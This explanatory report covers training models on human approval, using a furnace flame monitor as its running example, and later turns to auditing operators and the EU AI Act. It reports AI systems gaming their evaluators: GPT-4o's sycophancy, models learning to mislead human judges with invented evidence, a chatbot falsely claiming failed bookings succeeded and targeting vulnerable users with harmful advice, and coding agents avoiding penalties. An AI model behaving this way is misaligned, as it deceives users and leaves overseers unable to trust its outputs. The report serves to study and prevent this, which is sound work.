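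OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. (Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear.) A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more technical detail. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of rewards for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

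OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But the company did not report training the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from them.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

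The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A plant would repeat the mistake if it chose between two flame models by approval rate. ChatGPT's training also included other rewards to limit the effect of the ratings, whereas the feedback stage in the furnace study used only the operator's verdict.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

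The problem continued after the withdrawal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restored version had also been too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025, was less validating. But that October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian press report from October 2026, describes OpenAI as still trying to get ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

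Other companies' chatbots flatter people too. In May 2026 Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that its model Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and 38 percent of those about spirituality. These figures don't show whether training on approval was the cause.

### Pleasing the judge

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can win more approval without getting better at its task. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. After RLHF, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

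The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward based on general chatbot preferences and the other with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | FPR, before and after |
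|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. If each verdict of "correct" had given a reward of +1 and each verdict of "incorrect" a reward of −1, the average reward for a wrong answer would have risen from −0.18 to +0.30.

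The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they weren't simply trying less hard. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained control models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the likely cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

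Even a flame monitor that outputs only a number, with no text to persuade the operator, can gain approval by matching the operator's bias, as in the earlier example of operators who read every flame too high. LLaVA answers in text, so it could also learn persuasive wording, unless operators saw only the number.

The display can also make some numbers look more plausible than others. If the operator compares each flame with reference photographs labelled 4, 6 and 8 percent, an estimate of 6 matches a photograph but an estimate of 5.1 does not. If operators approve the labelled values more readily, the model will learn to round to them. If the screen plots recent estimates as a line, a sudden jump may look like a mistake even when the oxygen level has really changed. A model that receives several recent frames could then learn to lag behind real changes, although a model that sees one frame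 at a time cannot copy its previous estimate.

### Exploiting what the judge cannot see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of a system that learned to look right on camera. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one, and the software learned from their choices. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move into the camera's line of sight so that it looked as if it were holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

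In the accompanying paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues include instructions for people judging other simulated robots to consider only events they had witnessed in the clip. This helps people judge consistently, but it also means that behaviour counts as success if it looks convincing. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including cases in which systems bypassed human oversight of physical tasks. They conclude that machine learning often delivers what people asked for but not what they wanted.

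Chatbots can similarly exploit information hidden from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it. After training on these ratings, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

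In flame monitoring, the hidden quantity is the oxygen level. A monitor that only makes estimates can't stage a scene as the robot hand did, because it controls neither the camera nor the furnace. A model that also controlled the air supply might be able to. A flame's brightness depends mostly on temperature, so the model might find settings that make the flame resemble the reference photograph for 6 percent oxygen when the actual level was different. White lines were enough to fix the robot task because depth was already part of the scene. No marking on a flame image would show the operator the oxygen level unless it displayed an instrument's reading.

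### Finding the users who are easiest to influence

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users give misleading feedback. They repeatedly trained a chatbot on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by language models. In a therapy setting, some simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users approved of the harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately.

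The countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. The trained models often passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

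No real people took part, so these results show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common such users are. Like the study by Wen and colleagues, the experiment used models that are now old.

The images a flame model receives may contain clues about which operator is on watch. If the camera prints the time on each frame, the model could learn that operators approve almost any estimate near 6 percent after midnight. The dim flames in the earlier night-shift example could have the same effect. The model would then give careful estimates on the day shift and easily approved ones at night, without anything like a plan to deceive.

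### Too much of a useful reward

Training a model on a reward can help up to a point and then do harm, as the model keeps gaining reward that no longer tracks the real goal. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, documented the problem among real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could mark a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on predicted hearts, on separate groups of users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

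| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and with the largest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn, even when the user's message made no sense. Per million messages, this version received about 280 more hearts and produced roughly 21,000 more replies containing "bye", though many of those goodbyes were presumably appropriate.

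Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained to maximise hearts directly, and a strong correlation in ordinary use doesn't show that a reward will remain a good guide once a model starts to optimise it. Han and colleagues handled the problem by testing several weights and rejecting the largest. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

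Automatic checkers can also reward the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 training steps. In another study, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43 percent of its gain in reward, so much of the gain had come from wording.

For a flame model, the turning point depends on how good the model already is. If training eventually makes the model exactly copy the earlier operators who read every flame 1 point too high, its average error will be 1.0. That would be a large improvement for a crude model with a typical error of 3.0 (an average error of about 2.4). For a model with a typical error of 0.6 (an average error of about 0.5), it would roughly double the average error.

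This calculation is somewhat reassuring about the furnace study. The study's model ended with an average error of 0.45, so if the operators' verdicts shaped the final model, the operators probably didn't share a bias as large as 1.0 in the study's units.

### Products that improved on live feedback

Training on live feedback has also worked, most clearly where users' responses are closely tied to the result they want. The coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. In 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described training it on these choices, with new versions reaching users several times a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected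 reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the main benefit was fewer useless interruptions.

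The same arithmetic would cause trouble in flame monitoring if the model could decline to answer without penalty. With rewards of +1 and -1, an estimate has a positive expected reward only when the operator approves it more than half the time. The imprecise operator in the earlier calculation approved even a perfect estimate only 48 percent of the time, so a model that learned from this operator would maximize its reward by never giving an estimate.

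Cursor later trained its coding assistant, Composer, on users' responses and could release an updated version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a user trial, 2.28 percent more of the assistant's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The team runs separate tests on each new version before releasing it. They also argue that cheating is harder to hide from live users, who are trying to get work done and notice when the assistant fails. Furnace operators may notice less, since a wrong oxygen estimate can look normal.

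*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a video recommender on live signals from users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for a reward model. Both figures measure use of the app, so they don't show whether people were better off. A flame monitor has a clearer goal, and a plant with a sensor can check whether the model is achieving it.

### Learning only from people who respond

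Live systems need a rule for labelling outputs that users don't respond to, and the choice of rule can distort training. Meta's users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand, and Han and colleagues labelled all the others as negative examples, though many may have been good. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source project that similarly records a rejection if a programmer doesn't accept a code suggestion within 10 seconds.

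Discarding cases without a usable response can be worse. Cursor left out examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

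The same could happen with a flame model that answers in text. If the software discarded any answer without a readable number, the model could avoid low scores on difficult flames by describing the fire instead of estimating the oxygen level.

A more ordinary problem is that operators will be busiest during furnace disturbances. Suppose disturbances account for 5 percent of frames, and operators answer 90 percent of requests in normal operation but 30 percent during a disturbance. Then only 1.7 percent of their verdicts will concern disturbances.

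This would push the model toward normal-looking estimates. Suppose a hazy frame could show either a normal flame at 6 percent oxygen or a disturbance at 2 percent, and the operators' TPR and FPR are the same in both situations. If operators answered every request, the model would get more approval by estimating 2 whenever a disturbance was more likely than not. But they are three times as likely to answer in normal operation, so a correct estimate of 6 is three times as likely to be approved as a correct estimate of 2. The model therefore gets more approval by estimating 2 only if the chance of a disturbance is above 75 percent.

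Counting silence as rejection doesn't remove this bias. The table shows the average rewards for operators with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30:

| Situation | Accurate estimate | Inaccurate estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 90% answered | +0.62 | −0.46 | 1.08 |
| Disturbance, 30% answered | −0.46 | −0.82 | 0.36 |

The difference is still three times as large in normal operation, so the threshold is again 75 percent. Counting silence as rejection also adds noise. Under the 1/J² rule, verdicts from disturbances would carry about a third as much information as they would if the plant ignored unanswered requests. Either way, the model learns to favour a safe middling value on the frames where a warning would matter most.

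### When predictions change the fire

A monitor can also influence the process that operators later judge. In a simple version of this loop built by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then acted on the advice. Those who went ahead had a good short-term experience and rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users chose the harmful action. The researchers acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic, but it shows how a model can gain reward by changing what happens before the rating.

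A furnace operator may adjust the air supply in response to the model's estimate before rating it. Suppose the model correctly reports a level of 3 percent. The operator lets in more air, looks up half a minute later at a flame burning at 6 percent, and presses "inaccurate", so the model loses a point for a useful warning. Keeping the original frame on the screen until the operator answers would prevent this error.

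It would not prevent a slower one. Suppose the plant wants 6 percent oxygen and the model reads 1 point too high. The operator reduces the air until the screen shows 6, and the furnace then runs at 5. For the rest of the shift, the operator sees flames at 5 percent next to the number 6. After some weeks, the operator may come to think that a 6 percent flame looks like this. The operator's verdicts would then confirm the model's error, and the furnace would keep running with too little oxygen.

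The model would probably not learn to do this deliberately. In single-step training, each reward depends on one frame and one estimate, so training does not reward the model for making later flames easier to judge. Even when Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten turns, they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with training on one or two turns, though they attribute this to unstable training. The furnace loop can arise without such a strategy, as long as an operator acts on the estimates and later learns from the result.

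A good model can also narrow the range of flames it learns from. If its estimates help operators keep the furnace close to 6 percent, the camera will rarely record flames at 3 or 9 percent. The model will then receive few verdicts on those flames, and the operators will get little practice at recognising them.

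## How can operator verdicts be made reliable enough to train on?

A plant with a working oxygen sensor should train its flame model on the sensor and rely on operators only for what the sensor misses. If the plant does need their judgement, asking them to estimate the oxygen level before they see the prediction, instead of asking for a yes or no afterwards, would probably bring the biggest improvement. The plant should also check a sample of the answers against reference measurements and test every updated model before using it. Some of these safeguards have support from other fields, but none of the studies below tried them on operators who judge flames.

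### Training on instruments

*AI-Powered Flare Combustion Efficiency Estimation* used gas measurements rather than human verdicts to train its model. Researchers filmed a flare, a stack that burns off waste gas, while analysers measured carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. They converted the readings into combustion efficiency and trained the model to predict it from a single image.

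On frames held out for testing, the mean absolute error was 0.039, or about 4 percentage points if efficiency runs from 0 to 1. R-squared, the share of variation in efficiency that the predictions account for, was 0.822. The best of nine other image models had an error of 0.075 and an R-squared of 0.469.

These results probably overstate the model's performance. The researchers first discarded every frame whose image and label were not a close match according to an earlier version of the model, which may have removed the hardest cases. They then split the remaining frames at random, so neighbouring frames from the same video could appear in both the training and test sets.

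The researchers chose cameras because gas analysers are expensive, need frequent calibration and often fail in the harsh conditions at flare sites. A plant could take the same approach with a furnace by installing an analyser for a few weeks, taking readings across its usual fuels and loads, and training the model on them.

Operators can still add information when an instrument fails or drifts. In the kiln that Li and colleagues studied, deposits built up on the temperature probes in the zone that mattered most. An operator may notice that a reading has risen slowly while the flame has stayed the same. However, an operator who learned to read flames by watching that sensor may have learned its error too.

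Laboratory results also leave gaps, because staff at the same kiln sampled the product only about once an hour. A late result can still label the frame that the camera stored when staff took the sample, so operators are most useful between samples. They can also report faults that no sensor covers, such as a dirty lens or a flame lifting off its burner. For these, a button that names the fault, such as "camera problem", would be more useful than one marked "inaccurate".

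Even a few reference measurements can make training on verdicts safer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers periodically replaced a faulty automatic checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step kept some models improving when they would otherwise have stalled. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the answers that fooled the faulty checker.

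Which cases get a reference value also matters. In another study in their survey, models learned from their own majority answers. Correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A plant with few laboratory samples might likewise use some of them on flames that operators disagree about.

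### How many verdicts to check

To audit an operator, the plant compares verdicts with reference measurements and calculates the TPR and FPR. The number of cases it needs for each rate is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the rate and d is the margin of error, at 95 percent confidence. For a TPR near 0.80 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 accurate predictions.

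An FPR near 0.20 also takes 246 cases, but these must be inaccurate predictions, which are rarer. The better the model, the more predictions the plant has to check to find them:

| Share of predictions that are inaccurate | Randomly chosen predictions to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,230 |
| 10% | 2,460 |
| 5% | 4,920 |

At one verdict a minute, 2,460 verdicts take 41 hours. If both rates have a margin of 5 points, the margin for J is about 7 points, so when the measured J is 0.60, the true value could easily be 0.55 or 0.65. These figures apply to each operator separately, and to each shift if the plant wants to know whether night verdicts are worse. They also assume that the cases are independent. Verdicts on 246 frames from the same hour would be weak evidence of how well the operator judges in other conditions.

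If a reliable sensor records continuously, the audit requires almost nothing beyond the operator's time, because software can match each verdict with the reading at that moment. If the reference is a laboratory test, most plants can't test 2,460 samples, so it makes sense to focus on predictions that are likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 percent of all predictions are wrong, and a simple check, such as looking for a large jump from the previous estimate, flags a tenth of predictions, half of them wrong. The plant would then need to test only 492 flagged predictions to find 246 errors.

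In this example, though, the check misses half of the errors, and those may also be harder for operators to catch. The plant therefore needs a random sample of unflagged predictions too. When it calculates the FPR, it should weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Otherwise the result will cover only the errors the check can find.

There is no established minimum accuracy for operators. Gupta and Joshi report that training a language model on verdicts from automatic judges made it worse when the judges were at most 81 percent accurate and better when they were at least 92 percent accurate. The operator in the first example was right 86 percent of the time, which is between those figures. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of a judge's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, since the judge's accuracy can change as the model does.

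Chatbot developers also have to choose what to check people's judgements against. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists two options, agreement among the people themselves or agreement with "gold labels" that the designers prepare. Furnace monitoring has an advantage because its gold labels can come from an instrument.

### An estimate before the reveal

In a better procedure, the operator would see only the flame and estimate the oxygen level. The screen would show the prediction only after the operator had entered a number. The software would then compare the two numbers using the plant's written tolerance, so operators could no longer apply their own. The experiments on order of judgement suggest that the operator's first answer would be largely free of the machine's influence, provided the software doesn't let the operator revise it.

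Asking operators for a number instead of a verdict also makes their bias easier to measure. Take the operators who read every flame 1 point too high, with a random error of 0.5 points. If the plant compared 25 of their estimates with a reliable sensor, it would know the bias to within about 0.2 points (1.96 × 0.5 / √25) and could subtract it from later estimates. If the same operators gave yes-or-no verdicts, the plant would only see them reject many good predictions.

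Estimates also make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the software can train the model on them directly, as the flare researchers did with gas readings. This matters most for imprecise operators, who might still be able to teach the model even if they can barely judge its predictions. The operator with a typical error of 1.57 had a J of only 0.15 when judging the initial model. But if such errors are independent and centred on the true value, the average of 100 estimates of similar flames has a typical error of 0.16.

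### Corrections, comparisons and "cannot tell"

If the screen must show the prediction first, a corrected value is still more informative than a rejection, which doesn't indicate whether the prediction was too high or too low. But the correction will probably shift toward the prediction. Suppose an operator would have estimated 5.0 percent without help and the model predicts 6.4. If the operator gave the prediction the weight of 0.44 measured among pathologists, the correction would be 5.6. The screen should prompt for a number every time, because prompting only after a rejection would make approval the quicker choice, which reduced rejections in the emissions experiment.

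Another option is to show operators two estimates and ask which is closer. The operator with a typical error of 1.57 would choose a perfect estimate over one that is 1 point too low in about 62 percent of comparisons. Judging the estimates one at a time, with a tolerance of 1 point, the same operator would approve the perfect estimate 48 percent of the time and the low one 40 percent. The comparison separates the two estimates much more clearly, but it cannot show whether the chosen one is good enough.

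In the penicillin-reactor study by Gerold and colleagues, an expert compared clips and disfavoured any in which biomass exceeded the safety limit even slightly, so the reward model learned the limit only vaguely. Mixing clips of five, ten and twenty minutes helped. The three best controllers trained on the mixture all scored about 108 and never exceeded the limit.

The researchers also tried training the controller directly on the preferences, without a reward model. The best result was higher, at 112.19, but that controller exceeded the limit 1,857 times across the test runs. They spotted some of these problems early by plotting what each reward model would reward before using it. A flame team could do the same by plotting the approval rate against the model's error. A peak away from zero would be a sign of a shared bias.

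The reactor expert had an easier job than a flame operator, because the simulation supplied the concentrations that mattered. The expert could also rate two clips as equal, and the team skipped pairs that were impossible to tell apart.

A "cannot tell" button would serve the same purpose at a furnace. Suppose an operator judges two-thirds of frames with a J of 0.90 and guesses on the rest. If the operator answers every time, the overall J is 0.60, and 1,000 verdicts carry information worth 1,000 × 0.60², or 360. If the operator skips the frames that would be guesses, only 667 verdicts remain, but they carry more information, worth 667 × 0.90², or 540.

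Software should record "cannot tell" as a separate answer, not as a mild rejection. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) leaves ties out when measuring whether people agree, because a tie usually signals uncertainty instead of a conflicting opinion. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a labelling system for price statistics that sends such cases to an expert. At a furnace, uncertain cases could go to the laboratory. Dropping them would leave the model untrained on the most difficult flames. The software should also show the "cannot tell" button before the prediction, since people rarely admit uncertainty once they have seen a machine's answer.

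### Combining several operators

When several operators judge the same prediction, a majority vote treats them all as equally good. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, instead estimates how reliable each one is while working out which predictions are accurate. For flame verdicts, it would work like this:

1. Give each prediction a starting probability of being accurate, such as the share of operators who approved it.
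2. Treat those probabilities as correct for now, and estimate each operator's TPR and FPR and the overall share of accurate predictions.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each prediction is accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives the following rates and an overall share of accurate predictions of 0.80:

| Operator | TPR | FPR | Verdict on one prediction |
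|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | Inaccurate |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | Accurate |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | Accurate |

For step 3, the method compares how likely these verdicts are in each case:

- if the prediction is accurate: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.0168
- if it is inaccurate: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.0360

The probability that the prediction is accurate is 0.0168 / (0.0168 + 0.0360), or 32 percent. A majority vote would have labeled it accurate, but the method gives more weight to the one reliable operator than to the two weak ones.

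Beskorovainyi compared Dawid-Skene with two simpler methods on simulated annotators. Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels markedly better than a majority vote, and the main classifier trained on those labels was better too. A points system barely improved on the majority vote. It raised annotators' weights by 0.1, up to a maximum of 2, whenever they agreed with the consensus and lowered them by 0.1 when they didn't. The weight of anyone who agreed more often than not drifted toward the maximum, so the weights stopped distinguishing good annotators from mediocre ones.

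Two operators are too few for the method to work on verdicts alone. Their verdicts fill a four-cell table, which gives three independent numbers for five unknowns: two rates for each operator and the share of accurate predictions. This is why the three very different pairs of operators described earlier could produce the same agreement table. Three operators give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Since a furnace may have only one operator on watch, colleagues would have to judge stored frames later.

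The method also assumes that operators err independently. If they all learned from the same misleading photograph, the method will treat their shared mistake as correct and rate them as excellent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors overlapped so much.

Reference measurements help with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine labels from just two language models, and set the starting values with 400 labels that people had checked. A plant could likewise set the starting values with audited predictions, and keep the known answers for those predictions fixed throughout.

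### Weighting and correcting the reward

A plant that has audited its operators can give more weight to the better ones' verdicts. In the earlier example of two operators with J values of 0.60 and 0.10, the pooled 1,000 verdicts had an information value of 123, while the better operator's 500 alone had a value of 180. Weighting each verdict by the operator's J raises the total to 500 × 0.60² + 500 × 0.10², or 185. Discarding the weak operator's verdicts achieves nearly as much, so most of the benefit comes from identifying weak operators.

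A plant without reference measurements could give less weight to operators who contradict themselves on repeated cases. Ghafouri and colleagues propose such inconsistency as a warning sign for chatbot raters.

The plant can also correct the reward itself. Let r be 1 when the operator approves a prediction and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

(r − FPR) / J

For the operator with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, an approval gives a reward of 0.70 / 0.60, or 1.17, and a rejection gives −0.30 / 0.60, or −0.50. An accurate prediction then receives 0.90 × 1.17 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 1 on average, and an inaccurate one receives 0.30 × 1.17 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0, the same averages a perfect judge would produce. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) adapted this correction from work on mislabelled training data.

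The correction corrects the average rewards but makes individual rewards more variable. It multiplies their variance by 1/J², which is 2.8 for this operator and 44 for one with a J of 0.15, so the plant still needs as many verdicts as before. For a single operator with constant error rates, the correction may have no effect, because some algorithms subtract the average reward and divide by the spread, which cancels it.

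The correction is more useful when operators differ. If a lenient colleague has a TPR of 0.97 and an FPR of 0.54, a prediction receives 1.07 when the colleague approves it and −1.26 when the colleague rejects it, which happens much less often. Rewards again average 1 for accurate predictions and 0 for inaccurate ones, so the model no longer gains from being judged by the lenient operator. However, dividing by J exaggerates the verdicts of the least informative operators. Weighting each corrected reward by J² fixes this and gives J × (r − FPR).

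Gupta and Joshi describe a simpler correction, tested on language models, that needs only the rate at which a checker rejects correct answers. When researchers made the checker wrongly reject some correct answers depending on their format, the correction raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the reference answers contained the same mistakes the model made, even when researchers supplied the true error rates.

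Drifting error rates also weaken the correction. If the first operator becomes as lenient as the colleague but the plant keeps using the old rates, an inaccurate prediction earns (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 0.40, instead of 0.

The correction can do serious harm when operators have a systematic bias. The operators who read every flame 1 point too high had a TPR of 0.19, an FPR of 0.27 and a J of −0.08 when judging a model with a typical error of 1.0. Dividing by a negative J reverses the rewards. At a true level of 6.0 percent, the estimate of 7.0 that these operators favour would earn about −5, and the correct estimate about 1.4. An absurd estimate of 12, which they would never approve, would earn about 3.4, so the model would learn to give answers that nobody believes. A J near or below zero is a reason to stop using the verdicts rather than correct them.

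### Known test cases and shorter watches

A plant can mix test cases into an operator's queue, using stored frames that have a reliable reference value and pairing some with a correct prediction and others with a wrong one. The wrong predictions would supply the errors needed for an audit and keep errors from becoming so rare that operators stop looking for them. If 5 percent of predictions are wrong, adding about 190 wrong test cases to every 1,000 predictions would raise that share to 20 percent.

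The plant should tell operators that test cases exist and keep these cases off the live display, because someone might adjust the air supply in response to a false oxygen reading. It could show operators the right answers afterwards, giving them practice similar to the training for EPA's Method 9. The furnace study used no test cases, and their effect on flame verdicts is untested.

Shorter watches have better support, since breaks reduced the decline in Mackworth's clock experiments. They need not lose much information, because late verdicts can be less informative. In the earlier example, J fell from 0.60 to 0.43 during a shift, which made a late verdict about half as informative as an early one. The plant could ask for verdicts in short blocks early in the shift. To avoid neglecting night-time flames, it could save short clips of them for rested operators to judge the next day. None of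 the studies above tested whether people judge saved clips as well as live flames.

### Testing updates before release

The furnace study's algorithm updated the model continuously. A safer system would collect verdicts in batches, train a copy of the model and compare it with the current version on reference data. Beskorovainyi describes a pipeline that retrains a model once enough new labels have arrived and releases it only if it passes a test on data kept out of training, but the paper doesn't evaluate this step.

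The test has to use reference measurements because approval can rise while accuracy falls. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which a language model learned from its own majority answers, and its reward kept rising while the accuracy of those rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 training steps.

Both versions should estimate the same frames. If the difference between their absolute errors typically varies by 0.5 points from frame to frame, 400 independent frames are enough to detect an average change of about 0.05 points. The frames should come from many days and cover night shifts, low loads and disturbances, with a separate result for each condition, because estimates can improve overall while getting worse on dim flames. The plant should also replace some of the frames regularly, because if it chooses among many versions using the same frames, it will eventually pick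 one that just happens to do well on them.

Some faults will get through, so the plant should keep the previous version ready and decide what would trigger a return to it, such as an average error above a set limit on the week's laboratory samples. OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier ChatGPT model. A furnace may need a faster switch, and a rule for running without the monitor in the meantime. The plant should also record which verdicts trained each version, so that it can retrain without one operator's verdicts if an audit later shows they were misleading. The operators' sense of what a normal flame looks like may also have shifted while they worked with the faulty version, and restoring the model will not correct that.

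### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on both automation bias and feedback loops, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, must enable the people who oversee it to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on its output.

Making operators aware of automation bias may not achieve much on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier might warn operators about the bias in the manual but give them a screen where approval takes one click and rejection takes five.

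Article 15 of the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers systems that keep learning after they go into use. It requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This risk closely resembles what happens when operators adjust a furnace's air to match a wrong estimate and then judge later estimates by the resulting flames.

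Most monitors that only help a plant run efficiently would probably fall outside these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that endangers them if it fails. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that systems used only for optimisation or quality control don't qualify unless their failure creates health or safety risks.

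An oxygen monitor that shuts off a burner when the mixture becomes dangerous would be a safety component. A monitor that only helps operators make better activated carbon would not, unless a wrong estimate could lead them to create a dangerous mixture. Even a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to one of the categories in the Act:

| Type of monitor | When the high-risk rules apply |
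|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity or heating supply | From December 2, 2027 |
| Safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product-safety laws | From August 2, 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | Through the EU's separate machinery law, by August 2, 2028 |

The July 2026 amendment postponed these dates. Without it, the rules for critical infrastructure would have applied from August 2, 2026. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, which may matter more to furnace builders than the Act itself.

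A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether routine retraining on operators' verdicts would count as such a change. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. A plant that plans to keep retraining its monitor should check the final version.
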